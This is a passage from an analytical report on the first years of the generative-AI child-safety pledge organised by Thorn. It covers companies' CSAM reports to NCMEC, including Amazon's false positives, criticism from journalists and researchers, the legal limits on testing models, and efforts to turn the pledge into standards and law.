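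Reports of no CSAM are just as hard to interpret. Metaphysic found none, which is plausible because its system was closed and staff reviewed every file. Mistral AI also reported none among its users' uploads, but it had stopped using Thorn's hash-matching service and relied on its own classifiers, whose accuracy it would not disclose.

Amazon's figures are the clearest example of how large numbers can mislead. In 2024 it reported 30,744 items that it had detected automatically while checking training data and hosting models. In 2025 it reported 1,098,047 items from training data alone. Part of the 2025 total appeared in NCMEC's statistics, where readers could have mistaken it for a large number of AI-generated images. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, explained that the reports concerned material Amazon had found in its training data.

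Amazon's staff then reviewed the items and found that 99.60% were false positives. The company withdrew 1,093,671 reports, and the other 4,376 items were CSAM. Amazon did not explain the error rate in its report for 2025, but said it had since improved its detection. It had removed all the flagged files before training, so the mistakes probably did little harm to its models. But NCMEC received more than a million mistaken reports, although one purpose of the pledge was to make it easier to find real victims. The 2024 figure may contain similar errors, because Amazon did not mention any human review of those items.

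### Thorn's lessons from the first year

In its summary of the year, Thorn lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts, hundreds of removed models and millions of warnings to users, and concludes that Safety by Design "is effective" when companies apply it rigorously. Most of the published figures behind these totals come from Civitai. The totals count how often companies intervened. They aren't evidence that the amount of abuse material fell, because nobody measured how much people made before and after the pledge.

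The next lessons are more critical, and the first two match problems in the companies' answers on training data. General filters for sexual content are not enough to find CSAM, and removing CSAM from training data does not stop a model from combining lawful material to produce it. Thorn wants more companies to address the second problem, including in text models. It also wants outside experts to test models with legal protection, and it wants provenance methods that survive attempts to remove them.

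Thorn asked companies to give open-weight models the same protections as closed ones, such as clean training data and documented testing. It said model hosts and search engines could prevent much more harm. Hosts were not consistently testing uploads, and search engines were not consistently removing nudifiers from their results.

One lesson concerns AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions on their own, and coding models, which can write whole programs. Both were less common when the drafters wrote the pledge. Thorn saw no meaningful measures to stop people from using them to automate sexual extortion or build nudifiers. Among the companies it analyzed, it listed this gap only for Mistral AI.

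Finally, Thorn asked companies to tell NCMEC, when they know, whether an image is AI-generated, altered with AI or unaltered. Investigators could then prioritize cases in which a child may be in danger now.

### Reporting since October 2025

Thorn has moved to annual reports "for all companies who choose to participate". Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic had agreed to report every three months, so their updates are now due less often. The wording makes participation sound optional, although every signatory had agreed to publish its progress.

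In late August 2026, Thorn still directed readers to the first annual report. A web search on December 6, 2026 found no second one. A second report would have appeared around October 2026 if it had followed the first one's schedule, so it may only be late. Amazon has published its own report for 2025, which again refers to the pledge. The latest entries for Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic on Thorn's progress page are from January 2025, and the figures for them in Thorn's first annual report end in April 2025.

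## Outside evidence and criticism, 2024 to 2026

Thorn's reports rely on what companies chose to disclose. Journalists, a Stanford researcher and NCMEC have published other evidence, most of it about Civitai, Amazon and Invoke. This evidence covers what a host offered or what companies reported, so it gives little idea of how often any signatory's models still produce CSAM.

### Civitai and the payment companies

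A supplier called OctoML generated images for Civitai's users on Amazon's servers. Before Civitai signed the commitments, OctoML executives had said that some of these images "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The journalists also saw requests from users trying to get such images. After 404 Media's investigation, the two companies introduced new safeguards, including an image filter at OctoML.

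In 2025 the pressure came from card payment processors. Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made pictures of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It still lost its card processor, and from May 23 users could no longer start new memberships or buy the site's currency, which pays for generated images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people, a decision it attributed partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

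Most of this reporting concerns sexual images of adults who had not consented, so it is only indirect evidence about the pledge. A ban on models of real people should make it harder to sexualize an identifiable child, but it does not make up for Civitai's failure to test models before offering them. The payment companies could cut off Civitai's income, and they obtained broad changes to its rules. Thorn, by contrast, could only publish Civitai's answer when the company said in October 2024 that other work had taken priority over the pledge.

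The ban also had a limited effect on the models' availability. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models. Users organized to save copies and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, moved them to Hugging Face, which had not signed the pledge.

### Amazon's reports from training data

Amazon scanned its training data and removed what it flagged, as it had promised. But in January 2026 Bloomberg reported that NCMEC could do almost nothing with the resulting reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called them "inactionable" in the article, which also appeared as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online, so NCMEC could neither have it removed nor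 help police look for the people involved. Amazon gives NCMEC money and has a seat on its board, so NCMEC had reasons not to make this criticism publicly.

Amazon answered that it had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have the details NCMEC wanted. It had told NCMEC this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to its statement in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon also said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little. NCMEC told Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, that it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

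The pledge calls for companies to report confirmed CSAM, but Amazon reported everything its scanner flagged, before any human review. Reporting more than it had promised made the reports less useful. Neither US law nor the pledge required Amazon to say where it found each file.

Pfefferkorn criticized both organizations in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for synthetic images, text requests and real photographs in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of these reports and said none involved AI-generated material. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading. NCMEC had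 known for months that companies used the checkbox in different ways. It replied to Pfefferkorn that it was modernizing its reporting system, but that companies decide how much detail to provide.

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of its AI-related reports for 2025, in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
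| Other companies' training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it | Over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | Over 133,000 |

Pfefferkorn had concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The later figures make that look too optimistic. Even excluding Amazon's, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports that involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. Most of these had no text prompt, however, so it is hard to tell what the users were trying to do.

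The breakdown also complicates NCMEC's comparison between Amazon and its peers. Bloomberg reported that the other companies had together made just "a handful of reports", which gave more detail than Amazon's about where the material came from. NCMEC now counts over 12,000 reports about those companies' training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that their scans had found potential CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it scanned its data but had not reported any CSAM from it. Meta said it also scanned its data but would not say whether it had found any.

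David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg there had been "a big shift in the last year" in companies asking for help cleaning datasets. This suggests that some developers began such work well after April 2024, but Rust-Smith did not name the companies, so they may not be signatories.

After the criticism, Amazon gave NCMEC the web addresses of the files it had confirmed as CSAM and promised to include useful details in future reports where it has them. NCMEC saw significant improvement in early 2026. Publicity may have helped, as Thorn's strategy assumes it will, but that publicity came from Bloomberg and NCMEC, not from Thorn's reports.

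### Reporting by Invoke and others

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists 12 companies that each filed at least 100 reports in 2025 but, in more than half of them, gave too little information to show where the offense occurred. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a report to the right local police force.

Two signatories, Amazon (through its AI services) and Invoke, are on the list. Invoke had told Thorn that it reported every prompt its system flagged, but NCMEC's finding suggests that police could not easily act on many of the reports. NCMEC named Amazon, but not Invoke, among the companies that improved in early 2026.

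The list also includes xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, and Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with AI characters. Neither is among the eleven signatories. NCMEC says xAI's reports also improved significantly in early 2026. Thorn has no basis under a voluntary pledge to demand progress reports from either company, but the US reporting law can apply to companies whether or not they have signed.

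One mitigation in the white paper is for companies to mark a file as AI-generated when they report it to NCMEC, which Stability AI explicitly promised to do. NCMEC added this option to its form in October 2023. According to NCMEC, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated from January 2023 to December 2025, while its staff identified more than 158,000. The figures show that the mitigation is far from common practice, although a social network may not know how a user made a picture. They cover every company that reports to NCMEC, so they do not show which signatories neglected the mitigation.

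### Nudifiers and chatbots

Thorn asked young people who admitted making fake nudes of others how they had obtained the software. Of those who answered, 70% said they had downloaded it from their device's app store, according to Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026). This suggests that the software was easy for many of them to find, although the signatories had promised to remove nudifiers from their platforms and search results. Google, a signatory, runs one of the two largest app stores, and Apple, which did not sign, runs the other. The figure does not show how much each store contributed, and it depends on young people's willingness to admit what they did.

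The pledge is less clear about chatbots. It covers grooming text, but the nine sub-principles do not mention chatbots that play adult characters and engage sexually with children. In their summary of the first year, Portnoff and Simpson said search engines should stop listing these chatbots, along with nudifiers. This would sensibly extend the promise about harmful tools, but companies that signed in 2024 could fairly say they had not agreed to it.

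### Objections to the pledge itself

A company could follow the pledge and still leave several problems unaddressed, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. By contrast, a US law, the REPORT Act of 2024, required online services to report child sex trafficking and online enticement as well as CSAM. In 2025, reports of trafficking rose by 323% and reports of enticement by 158%. NCMEC attributes much of the change to the new duty. More reports do not necessarily mean that children are safer, as Amazon's case shows, but the increase suggests that many companies had not been reporting these crimes voluntarily.

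The lack of outside checks is hard to fix. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a 2026 paper from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists 15 open research problems, including how an outside auditor could tell whether a company's safeguards work. Existing assessments mostly test a single model, while a real product combines a model with filters, account rules and human reviewers. Companies may also have little incentive to give auditors the access they need. Portnoff led the drafting of the pledge, so the paper is partly the organizers' own account of what the pledge cannot yet achieve.

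Open-weight models pose the largest technical difficulty because anyone can train them further. Researchers have proposed models that lose their abilities if someone tries to train them to produce CSAM, but methods for making a model resistant often require training it on CSAM, which is illegal to possess. If a developer finds CSAM in the training data after release, the surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive. Cheaper methods of making a model "forget" a concept are not guaranteed to work.

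Hosts have a related problem, because Thorn's list of known abuse models uses hashes that recognize only exact copies, and a small modification can be enough to evade it. Kale and colleagues also see a risk in the model cards that the white paper recommends for hosts that cannot test, since offenders can use a card that discloses missing safeguards to choose a model. Civitai had given Thorn the same reason for not adding child safety sections, and the Kale paper makes its hesitation look more reasonable. Kale and colleagues add that disclosure helps only if hosts refuse to release models without safeguards.

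Many people who modify models are hobbyists. They may have no safety staff, and a pledge by large companies does not bind them. Kale and colleagues found little research on how to persuade them to adopt safeguards.

The pledge has had some influence beyond its signatories. Runway, which makes AI video tools and is not one of the eleven, wrote in May 2026 that its approach "closely aligns" with the principles. *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) describes measures to keep all sexual content out of Runway's training data, including content that shows only adults. This goes further than the pledge requires. Runway also says it reported 516 cases to NCMEC in 2025. These are again a company's own claims, and Runway has no commitment to Thorn to keep publishing them.

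### Thorn's commercial interest

Thorn sells products that help companies carry out the measures it recommends. In *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025), a guide for customers, Thorn offers software for scanning training data, user requests and model outputs, along with red teaming, policy writing and advice on Safety by Design. It cites having "convened the world's top AI companies" as a reason to hire it.

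Thorn sells specialized tools to companies, which creates two conflicts of interest. It may hesitate to criticize its customers, and it benefits when companies conclude that they need such tools. It has good technical reasons for its lesson that general filters for sexual content are not enough, but a seller of specialized tools would be expected to say the same.

There is no direct evidence that Thorn softened a report for a customer. Some companies chose not to receive a gap analysis. Signing did not commit companies to buying from Thorn. Amazon uses Thorn's software for its photo storage service but not for scanning training data. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own CSAM detection tool and guidance for developers, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. An outside auditor with no products to sell would remove much of the doubt. Thorn's guide advises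 companies to allow independent safety audits.

### Why companies cannot simply test for CSAM

Testing whether a model will generate CSAM may itself be a crime, whereas a developer can test for most other dangerous abilities by asking the model to do the forbidden thing and seeing whether it complies. Kale and colleagues write that intentionally generating CSAM is illegal, and that prompting a model for it to study its training data violates US law. Researchers also have no standard dataset for evaluation, because few organizations are allowed to hold the material, so they cannot easily compare one company's safeguards with another's.

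Besides the indirect tests in the white paper, Kale and colleagues suggest several lines of research:

- Auditors could examine a model without generating any images.
- Researchers could study lawful substitute concepts to learn how much data cleaning is enough to stop a model from combining two ideas.
- They could look inside the model for the components that combine those ideas, then weaken them.
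- They could develop ways of detecting CSAM in a model's training data without prompting the model for it.

None of these methods is ready to replace direct testing. According to the paper, nobody has yet explored auditing a model's ability to produce CSAM by examining its internals. Results from tests on substitute concepts might not carry over, because a model that fails to combine two harmless concepts could still combine the dangerous ones.

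Thorn had asked for legal protection for testers by October 2025, and Kale and colleagues still described the legal barrier to testing in 2026. Runway tests its models only "to the extent legally permissible", a limit much like the one in the pledge. Until the law clearly protects testers, companies have a legitimate reason for some of the gaps in their testing, and outsiders have trouble telling when a company is using the law as an excuse.

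### From promise toward requirement

Thorn does not present the pledge as sufficient by itself. In December 2025, it described a strategy of publishing companies' progress, turning the safeguards into technical standards that outsiders can audit, and working with policymakers on legislation (Thorn, 2025). This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the pledge has no penalty for breaking it, if the standards and laws are adopted.

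The most direct successor is a draft recommended practice from IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards. It would apply Safety by Design throughout a generative model's life, whether the model is open or closed. IEEE authorized the project on March 21, 2024, a month before the companies announced their pledge. Michael Simpson of Thorn chairs the working group, which voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. IEEE had not approved the document a year later. In August 2026, IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* still listed it as a project, P3462, with no approval year, and it is not among the new standards that IEEE (2026) listed for June to September. Even if approved, it would be voluntary unless a regulator or customer required it.

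In December 2025, Thorn also wrote and released a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. The protocol covers training, release, hosting and moderation, and adds practices to the 2024 mitigations to address newer forms of abuse. The institute's involvement gives the recommendations more authority, but Thorn calls the protocol a "roadmap" and doesn't mention any duty to follow it.

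The European Union has come closest to making such measures mandatory. Thorn contributed to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By Thorn's account, the code requires companies to document how they remove CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect society widely. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is legally binding. The documentation would also give regulators something to check, unlike the pledge's promise to remove CSAM.

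In the United States, OpenAI published proposals in April 2026 to strengthen child protection law, with feedback from Thorn, NCMEC and state attorneys general. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) presents them as a response to the need for stronger shared standards. In November, OpenAI also signed a new charter on AI and children at the Paris Peace Forum and pledged $2 million for research, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.
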